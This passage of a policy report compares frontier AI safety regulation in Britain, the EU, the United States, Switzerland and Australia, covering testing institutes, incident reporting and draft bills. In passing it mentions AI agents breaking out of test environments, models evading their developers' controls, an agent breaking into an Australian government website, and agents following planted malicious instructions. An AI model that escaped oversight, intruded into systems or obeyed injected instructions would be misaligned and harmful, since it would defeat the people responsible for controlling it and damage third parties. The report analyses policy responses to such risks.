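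The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, criticised this arrangement in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The table lists each gap with Britain's current position and the closest EU rule.

| Gap | Britain now | Closest EU rule |
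|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | No thresholds in law | Developers set their own criteria under the Code of Practice |
| Access to models | Developers choose whether to give AISI access | The AI Office can demand access |
| Independent checks of safety claims | AISI checks what developers let it check | The AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
| Internal use, training and containment | No specific rules | Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies |
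| Safety evidence before release | Developers publish what they choose | Code signatories send a report to the AI Office |
| Incident reporting | No general duty on AI developers | Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents |
| Power to stop a release | No specific power over frontier models | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Irreversible release of open models | No specific safeguards | Open systemic-risk models carry the same safety duties as closed ones |
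| Liability and redress | General law on negligence and faulty products | New product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026 |
| Whistleblowers | General employment law | EU whistleblower protection covers breaches of the AI Act |

"Irreversible release" refers to the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer can switch off a chatbot on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The committee was especially concerned about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are cheap and easy to adopt and could become widely embedded in the British economy.

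The committee wants to combine targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, rights and remedies for users, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure that convention in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

The MPs present much of this as a way to increase growth. They cite estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. They argue that Britain will get these gains only if people trust AI enough to use it, and that AI agents breaking out of test environments have damaged that trust. But the productivity estimates do not show how much of the gain depends on regulation. Many people already use AI tools they distrust, and a testing law might do little to change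 the mind of a company that finds the tools unreliable.

Some of the gaps would be much easier to fill than others. Parliament would need little cooperation from companies in California to protect whistleblowers in British offices or clarify who pays when an AI system causes harm. Compulsory access to models and a power to stop releases would be harder to introduce, because they affect whether and when a foreign company can sell in Britain.

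### Reynolds and Byrne

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law making testing compulsory on 6 December. He told the BBC that if Britain passed one, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models", Constantin reported. He also argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players but no rules. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) links his argument to the fact that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China.

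Just before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm. That would not necessarily require a law, but her speech made it harder to present pre-release testing as a fringe demand.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, because the AI Act already applies market-access rules of this kind to developers in California, and a British act could do the same. His committee conceded that most of the leading developers are beyond Britain's "jurisdictional reach", but that is true only of their offices and data centres abroad, not of their sales to British customers. Britain also has a developer to regulate at home, since Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, has its head office in London.

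It is harder to say whether the companies would accept Parliament's terms, and misjudging their response would have serious consequences. Narayan told Parliament that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) makes a similar point about a flaw found with the help of OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. If attackers abroad could use a new model while British defenders waited for it, the delay could do real damage.

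### Would companies leave?

The EU is the best evidence against Reynolds's fear. The leading American developers have kept selling in Europe despite the AI Act's fines and the Commission's power to withdraw models, and most signed the whole Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed even after receiving formal information requests.

Britain has a smaller example of its own. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into Elon Musk's platform X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature and stayed in Britain. But the restriction took little effort, because a company can block one kind of image in one country without changing the underlying model.

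Neither case settles the argument. Britain's economy is only about a fifth the size of the EU's, so a developer would give up much less by leaving. The proposed duty also differs from the AI Act, which makes developers test their own models and report the results but does not make them wait for a government to finish its own tests. China requires official checks before a company can offer a chatbot to the public, and the leading American developers do not sell there. But they have so many other reasons to stay out of China that their absence is weak evidence of how they would treat Britain.

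The profit model used earlier for the EU helps narrow the disagreement. A British law could stop a developer selling a model in Britain until the tests were complete, but the developer could still launch everywhere else. Suppose the tests took four weeks and the model would otherwise sell for a year. The delay would cost the developer at most 4/52, or about 8 per cent, of its British profit from that model. The loss would probably be smaller, because many customers would keep paying for the previous version. A developer that left Britain to avoid this loss would also give up the other 92 per cent.

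Two things could change that calculation. If the tests were slow or their outcome unpredictable, a developer might decide that Britain was not worth the trouble until a model was several months old. A developer might also fight a British law harder than its British sales justify, for fear that 20 other governments would copy the law and each insist on its own tests. Britain could ease both worries by setting a deadline for the tests and accepting results the developer had already produced for the EU.

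Late releases therefore look like a more realistic danger than a complete loss of access, and Britain already has them. Smith cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, but Britain reached 7 per cent without a frontier AI law. Parliament could reduce the harm from delays by letting government cyber teams and the operators of essential services use a model during testing.

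### The risk to AISI's early access

Constantin, citing The Guardian, reports that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. This is a better argument against legislation than the fear that developers would withdraw their models from Britain, because a developer can stop showing AISI its unreleased models without losing the British customers it would lose by leaving.

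If AISI became a regulator or passed its findings to one, a developer would also have a motive to share less with it. At present, the developer gets free testing from a strong team, and nothing AISI finds can lead directly to a fine. With a regulator involved, the developer's lawyers would want to check everything before it was shared.

Parliament could give testing and regulation to separate bodies. Britain has a similar split in aviation, where one body investigates accidents to prevent more of them and another regulates the airlines. A law could also require developers who sell a model in Britain to give AISI access to it. But developers may voluntarily give AISI more than any law would require, such as their own engineers' time or a version of the model with its safeguards removed. If they responded to a law by providing only the legal minimum, AISI's tests could get worse even though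 its right to access was firmer.

But the voluntary system has not made AISI's access secure. Narayan said in October that the government had spent weeks working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so regulation cannot explain why this took so much work. The US government's involvement suggests that the decision rests partly with Washington, which had already applied export controls to AI models in June. Britain may stay on good terms with the companies by not legislating, but that cannot stop an American administration from restricting what they share.

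### The October clause in the cyber bill

While Reynolds was arguing against a testing law, Parliament was close to passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which might allow ministers to require some tests. The government introduced the bill in November 2025 to protect services such as energy, health and drinking water from cyber attacks. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a regulated organisation would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72 hours. Data centres and some technology suppliers would also have to warn affected customers.

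These rules mainly cover organisations that run important services and the companies that manage their IT. A frontier developer would not fall under them just by selling a chatbot in Britain.

On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could also deal with AI-driven cyber attacks and loss of control. He mentioned reporting near misses, reducing AI risks across organisations, and investigating AI incidents better. A government amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Ministers would fill in the details later through consultation and secondary legislation (regulations made under powers in an act). The clause would therefore let ministers make rules, but developers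 would face no new duties on the day it became law.

In Smith's reading, the bill would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refuse. If a British energy company or data centre used a foreign developer's model, the developer could count as a critical supplier and fall within the bill.

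Smith opposed the clause, and the government describes its purpose much more modestly. Both could be right, since ministers may intend to use a broad power narrowly. But if Smith is right about its breadth, the government has asked Parliament for the power to impose some of the tests that Reynolds says should not be compulsory. The power would apply only where a model supports an essential service, so a developer could avoid it by refusing to supply those customers. That would leave hospitals and power companies without some of the best tools for defending their networks.

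Several parliamentarians wanted a stronger power to intervene in an emergency. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations under the bill to let the secretary of state shut down a data centre, or the AI systems it runs, as a last resort. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that in September peers were also calling for an emergency "kill switch". Such a power would work best on computers in Britain. If a dangerous model ran in Virginia, a British minister could cut off its use in a British data centre but could not stop the model from running.

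The bill has nearly finished its passage through Parliament. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December. The bill can become law only when both Houses agree on the same text. Even then, the promised consultation and regulations make it unlikely that an AI developer will face duties under the clause before 2027.

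Regulators would also need more staff to use any new powers. A Lords committee warned in November that the bill fell short of the security standards Britain needs, and urged ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce the rules, as Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

### What British users get from EU law

British users already benefit from much of the work that developers do to meet EU rules, because testing, safety training and protection against theft apply to the model itself, and people in Britain and the EU use the same model. British users may not get the same filters and watermarks, since a company can switch these on by country.

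The Commission's powers do not extend to Britain. If it ordered a model off the EU market, the developer could keep selling it to British customers. The developer might fix the fault everywhere, especially if it was in the model itself, but Britain would have no legal power to require this.

Britain also has no right to the information that developers send to the AI Office. AISI can partly make up for this by testing models directly, and its results may be more useful than a company's account of its own tests. But testing a finished model does not show how the developer used earlier versions internally, what it plans to build next, or whether it has kept an incident quiet. Britain had a similar problem with chemicals after Brexit, when it lost access to the safety data held by the EU's regulator.

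Article 78 of the AI Act may offer a way round this, because it allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries if the two sides have an agreement to protect it. Britain could seek such an agreement without passing a testing law. But the article refers to "regulatory authorities", and AISI is not a regulator, so the government might first have to choose another body to receive the information or change AISI's legal status.

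## The United States: light federal law and stricter states

The United States has a government testing body much like Britain's AISI and no federal law on frontier safety. But most frontier developers are based there, so American companies have safety duties to the European Commission that Congress has never imposed on them. Their strictest duties at home come from the states, mainly California and New York.

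### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter version of RAISE in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law copies much of SB 53, in places almost word for word, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

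Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so continued training can bring an older model above 10^26. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

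California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results when they release a model.

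Neither state sets a minimum level of safety for models. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its promises or misleading the public, but not for promising too little.

Both laws are clearer than the AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. European lawyers still disagree about how far the AI Act covers such models. Under both state laws, the framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades its developer's oversight. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of these risks, normally every three months. California has been entitled to these summaries since January.

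California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, though smaller ones must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models.

Legislators in both California and New York dropped tougher terms. An earlier version of California's bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required yearly outside audits from 2030, and the maximum penalty was once $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's original act banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

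### Location or sale

RAISE applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so it is both a territorial rule and a market-access rule. It covers a San Francisco company that sells to New Yorkers and a company that trains a model in Buffalo but sells it only abroad. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, a negligible sum for a frontier developer.

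SB 53 has no clause on where it applies. It covers anyone who has trained a frontier model, though Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws stop at the state's borders. A court would probably look for a link to California, and sales there might be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, so they are covered on any reading. If sales are enough, either company would still be covered after moving to Texas unless it also stopped serving Californians.

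### The state laws beside the EU's

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills and the EU's Code of Practice. All nine called for a safety framework, its publication in some form, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. They differed much more on which models and harms to cover. The table compares the two state laws with the EU's rules.

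| Duty or power | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Published safety framework | Full version to the AI Office, public summary where needed | Published, with redactions allowed | Published, with redactions allowed |
| Risk assessment | Catastrophic risks and wider harms, such as large-scale manipulation | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks |
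| Incident reports | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Outside evaluation | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose how far they used it | Optional, but developers must disclose how far they used it |
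| Whistleblowers | General EU whistleblower law | Specific protection, plus an anonymous channel at large developers | No specific protection |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |

The Code's exceptions to outside evaluation are fairly generous. A developer can skip the evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

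EU fines can be much larger than state fines. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 200 times New York's highest penalty for a single violation. A state could seek penalties for several violations at once, but it would need a great many to reach the EU's maximum.

The EU also covers more models. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI of three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. Epoch AI counted no Anthropic models above the state threshold, but Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* names Anthropic among the companies RAISE covers.

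CSIS argues that these similarities arose because the rules developed together, rather than through a de jure Brussels effect. The 10^26 threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the EU's negotiators also used as a benchmark. Some people also worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported an earlier Californian bill and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on the Code and on the expert report that preceded SB 53. CSIS makes a good case, though OpenAI's request that California align its rules with the EU's suggests that European law had some influence as well.

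### One set of documents, several regulators

A developer can meet much of this with a single set of documents. If it writes its framework to cover the EU's longer list of risks, it can publish the same framework for California and New York. Both states also accept risk summaries in a system card, the technical report developers often publish with a new model. In the earlier cost model, using the European version everywhere adds almost no cost.

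Publication also helps governments that have no frontier AI law. Anyone in the UK or Australia, for example, can read what California requires developers to publish. The EU's model reports contain more detail, but they go to the AI Office in confidence.

Incident reports are harder to combine because the regimes define incidents differently. Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody gets hurt. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to report the theft within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither state law would require a report, because both count the theft of weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted as an incident in California only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

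When an incident must be reported in every jurisdiction, the developer has to work to the shortest deadline. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and injures someone, New York requires a report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless the danger is imminent. The developer could send both states the same report within 72 hours. Both states may accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule if one is adopted, but neither law lets a company substitute a report made to the EU.

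States could soon also differ on outside audits. CSIS reports that Illinois approved a bill, SB 315, that requires independent evaluation of frontier developers. A company would then need auditors for Illinois even if California and New York never require them. But an audit would examine the same framework and model the company uses everywhere, so people in other states and countries would get much of the benefit.

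### The warnings about SB 1047

California's legislature had first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and to report incidents within 72 hours. It would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out large computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found it too burdensome at the time.

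In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the threat to leave made no sense, because the bill would cover companies doing business in California wherever they were headquartered. Google and Meta also objected to the bill. Anthropic concluded, after winning amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it.

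Wiener was right about most of the bill, because a developer that moves away must still follow a market-access rule to sell in the state. A developer could perhaps have avoided the duties on computing clusters by renting computers in another state. Kwon's warning was partly about people and start-ups, who might choose another state for its general attitude to AI even if no rule forced them to leave.

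Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that by focusing on the largest models, it could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco. In October 2025, a month after the signing, OpenAI promised California's attorney general that it would remain in the state, as part of an agreement over its corporate restructuring. SB 53, a disclosure law with small fines, did not drive the companies out. That is much weaker evidence about whether SB 1047 would have done so, because it would have cost them far more.

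Some people in the industry have spent money on politics instead of moving. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Leading the Future, a political fund with backers from the AI industry, chose Alex Bores, the author of RAISE, as its main target in the 2026 elections and planned to spend many millions on advertisements against his campaign for Congress. A political campaign is cheaper than moving a laboratory, and if it changes the law, it also helps with rules that would still apply after a move.

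### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In 2025 Republicans tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Later that year they tried to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, but dropped the attempt.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal funding from them. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 and RAISE stand unless Congress or a court acts against them.

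The bipartisan work in Congress began with a draft called the Great American AI Act, released in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have created federal duties for frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override the states' frontier laws.

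In July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which became the main frontier bill in Congress. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's stronger audits and narrower override of state law, according to reactions collected by Capitol Releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that in September senators were also drafting a bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws.

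Supporters of overriding state laws say that companies need one national standard instead of fifty. This argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety, where California and New York have laws with nearly identical texts. The argument could become stronger for frontier safety if Illinois insists on audits or New York's regulator uses its broad power to write further rules. Trahan's office made a different argument in a question-and-answer paper on the June draft, saying that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal standard so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

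Opponents worry that Congress would replace working state laws with something weaker, or leave states no room to respond to new dangers. LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the June draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It proposed a similar bill with a narrower override of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Congress has passed none of these bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, noted in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

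If federal law overrode state laws without imposing duties of its own, American developers would still write frameworks and assess risks for the EU, but no public authority in the United States could penalise them for breaking those frameworks. Americans would then depend on the European Commission for enforcement, much as the British do now.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico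 Reports* (2026). California uses similar thresholds to decide which risks a company must study, but Anthropic's draft adds the word "imminent" and uses them to decide when the government may act.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models from time to time. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

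Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the draft bill, evaluators would not need a licence and the government would have to prove the danger in court. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, criticized the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), calling it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. If a law lets the government block a model under strict conditions, a company can argue that Congress did not want officials to use older powers to block one, and courts might agree. Hashim also feared that a weak law would use up the political will for a stronger one.

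Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft put existing ideas into legal language and left out some things Anthropic would eventually like in law. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is showing Congress what it would accept, so the omissions matter.

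A reasonable argument for the court test is that an administration with broad power to block models could use that power against companies it dislikes. The government had already restricted Anthropic's two leading models under the June export order. But imminent danger is very hard to prove for a model that nobody has released yet. By the time officials could show a court that an attack was close, the model might already be in use.

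### A testing body inside the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the federal government. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. According to CSIS, it has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. An executive order in June 2026 set up a wider framework for giving the government early access to models, but companies choose whether to take part.

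Unlike a regulator, CAISI cannot fine a developer, demand a fix or delay a release after testing a model. It can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download them. In 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way, and found that agents built on them were far more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

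The main frontier bills would strengthen federal oversight in different ways. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI a legal basis and a director appointed by the commerce secretary, but its independent evaluators were private organisations. A legal basis would protect CAISI from closure by a future administration, but it would not necessarily give CAISI any power over companies.

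CAISI still has one advantage over Britain's AISI, which is that it belongs to the Commerce Department, and that department also runs the office that administers many American export controls. A worrying test result could therefore, in principle, help persuade officials to restrict a model's sale abroad, even if they had no power to stop its release at home. This gives developers a reason to take CAISI seriously, but an export restriction would only protect foreigners from the model, or deprive them of it, while Americans could continue to use it.

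### Washington's pressure on Brussels

A government with lighter rules can also try to weaken stricter rules abroad, as the Trump administration has done openly. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers that changes to their digital rules could bring lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

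The threat over chips is especially serious for AI because European data centres depend on American-designed chips. A shortage would slow the AI companies that the EU is trying to build up, whereas a tariff on steel hurts an unrelated industry.

The Commission nevertheless published the Code in July 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect the following month. It also proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems. American pressure may have been one reason, but dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had also publicly asked for a two-year pause. If Washington's main aim was to free frontier developers from the Act, it has made little progress so far.

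Pressure on enforcement would be harder to detect. If a developer faces a possible $600 million fine and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the Commission will impose it, its expected cost is $120 million. If tariff threats cut that chance to 5 per cent, the expected cost falls to $30 million without any change to the law. Trump's threats after the EU fined Google may work this way. The Commission's decision whether to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will be an early sign of how much such threats matter.

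California and New York make it harder for American officials to argue against European AI rules, because both states now also require safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports. Officials can still complain about the size of European fines or the breadth of European rules. The conflict may give the administration another reason to want a federal override of state laws.

Few other governments could put this kind of pressure on the EU, and some would lose if it worked. If the Commission became more cautious about enforcing its safety rules, people in Britain would lose some of the protection those rules now give them, and the British government has no vote on EU decisions.

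## Switzerland and Australia: relying on rules made elsewhere

Neither Switzerland nor Australia has a general AI act, and both have less bargaining power than Britain or the United States. Switzerland has built a public language model that follows EU rules. Australians mainly use models made abroad. In June 2026, an AI agent run by one of the foreign developers broke into an Australian government website.

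### A Swiss model built for EU law

Apertus is a family of open language models from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained the models on the centre's supercomputer in Lugano and released the first version in September 2025. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes an attempt to fix two weaknesses of earlier open models: little regard for the rights of people whose data went into them, and poor coverage of languages other than English. The report's full title describes the models as "compliant", and two of the project's advisers came from Vischer, a Swiss law firm.

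The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13), or 63 per cent of the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. Apertus is therefore well short of the frontier, and the EU's duties on safety testing, security and incident reporting don't apply to it unless the Commission designates it. Because the model is open source, its developers need only have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

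Respecting copyright took the Apertus team considerable work. Many websites have a robots.txt file that lists pages automated crawlers should not visit. If a site had blocked AI crawlers, the team also removed its pages from copies of the web collected years earlier. It then filtered out toxic text, personal information and material without a permissive licence.

The team also changed the training method to make the model less likely to reproduce its training text. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a text. The team trained Apertus with the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation that corrects the model's errors. The model still learns from the passage as a whole, but it is never trained to predict the complete sequence, which makes word-for-word repetition much harder.

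The developers published more than EU law required. Besides a training summary for the EU, they released documentation based on the Code of Practice, the training code, the data preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the model, so a researcher in Brazil can check how the team handled opt-outs without a regulator's help.

The Swiss team likely had several reasons to comply with EU rules. In the Commission's view, the team placed Apertus on the EU market by uploading it to a public repository. A university that gives a model away might argue that it is not acting in the course of business, but companies that want to build products on Apertus for European customers would still prefer a model with the required documentation. Honoring opt-outs also changes the training data, so a separate Swiss version that ignored them would have needed a second training run. That would have made little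 sense for a publicly funded project meant to show that a compliant model was possible.

Apertus is good evidence that developers outside the EU can build models that comply with EU rules, but weaker evidence that the rules caused them to do so. Its team wanted to respect data owners anyway, and had no shareholders pressing it to use every available web page.

### What Swiss law leaves out

In February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to change Swiss law only where the treaty required it. Most changes would apply to specific sectors, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The government also wanted non-binding measures, such as industry agreements, and asked for a draft law for public consultation by the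 end of 2026. After the consultation, parliament must still pass the law, and voters can demand a referendum.

The convention covers public bodies that use AI and companies acting on their behalf. Each country decides how to deal with risks from other companies. The convention has no computing threshold and does not require frontier developers to send model reports to a regulator, so ratifying it will not give Switzerland an equivalent of the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models.

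A Swiss developer's duties depend on where its customers are. A company in Geneva that sells a closed model only to Swiss customers has to follow Swiss data protection, copyright and liability law, but none of the AI Act's duties on models. Those duties apply once it starts selling the model in Germany. Switzerland has about nine million people, so few developers would give up the EU market to keep the lighter rules.

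Copyright is one area where lighter Swiss rules can matter. Swiss law has an exception for copying works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it. A Swiss research team with no plans to release its model in the EU could therefore rely on that exception and ignore some of the opt-outs that the Apertus team respected.

The larger gap is in Swiss authorities' legal powers. If the Apertus team had ignored opt-outs, the European Commission could have investigated it under the EU AI Act, but no Swiss authority could have enforced the duty to respect them. If someone trained a far more capable model in Lugano and kept it for internal use, no Swiss frontier-safety law would require them to tell the government about its risks.

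### How Australia dropped its guardrails

Australia came closer to binding rules. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, such as testing and record-keeping, and suggested applying them to advanced general-purpose models too. That November a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law. The guardrails were still under consideration in July 2025, when the TGA's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) mentioned them as a way to fill gaps in existing law.

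A month later the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, urged ministers to pause the guardrails until they had finished checking where existing laws fell short. It expected large economic gains from AI and thought new AI-specific rules should be a last resort. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left the guardrails out. The law firm White & Case's *Year in Review* (2025) lists them as "abandoned".

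Under the plan, existing laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and each regulator handles AI in its own field, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. The Australian Government repeated this position in April 2026 in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*.

Relying on existing regulators works reasonably well for many everyday uses of AI. A medicines regulator is better placed to judge a diagnostic tool than a new AI regulator would be. Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, distinguished such everyday harms from a "second horizon" of high-impact risks from frontier AI. No existing regulator had clear responsibility for those frontier risks.

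The government responded with a safety institute. Ayres (2025), the industry minister, said it would carry out technical assessments, publish research and work with other countries. It received A$29.9 million, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*, about a quarter of what Britain's AISI spends in a year. Like AISI, it could not compel developers to do anything. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, dismissed the plan's safety content as little more than "a single dot point".

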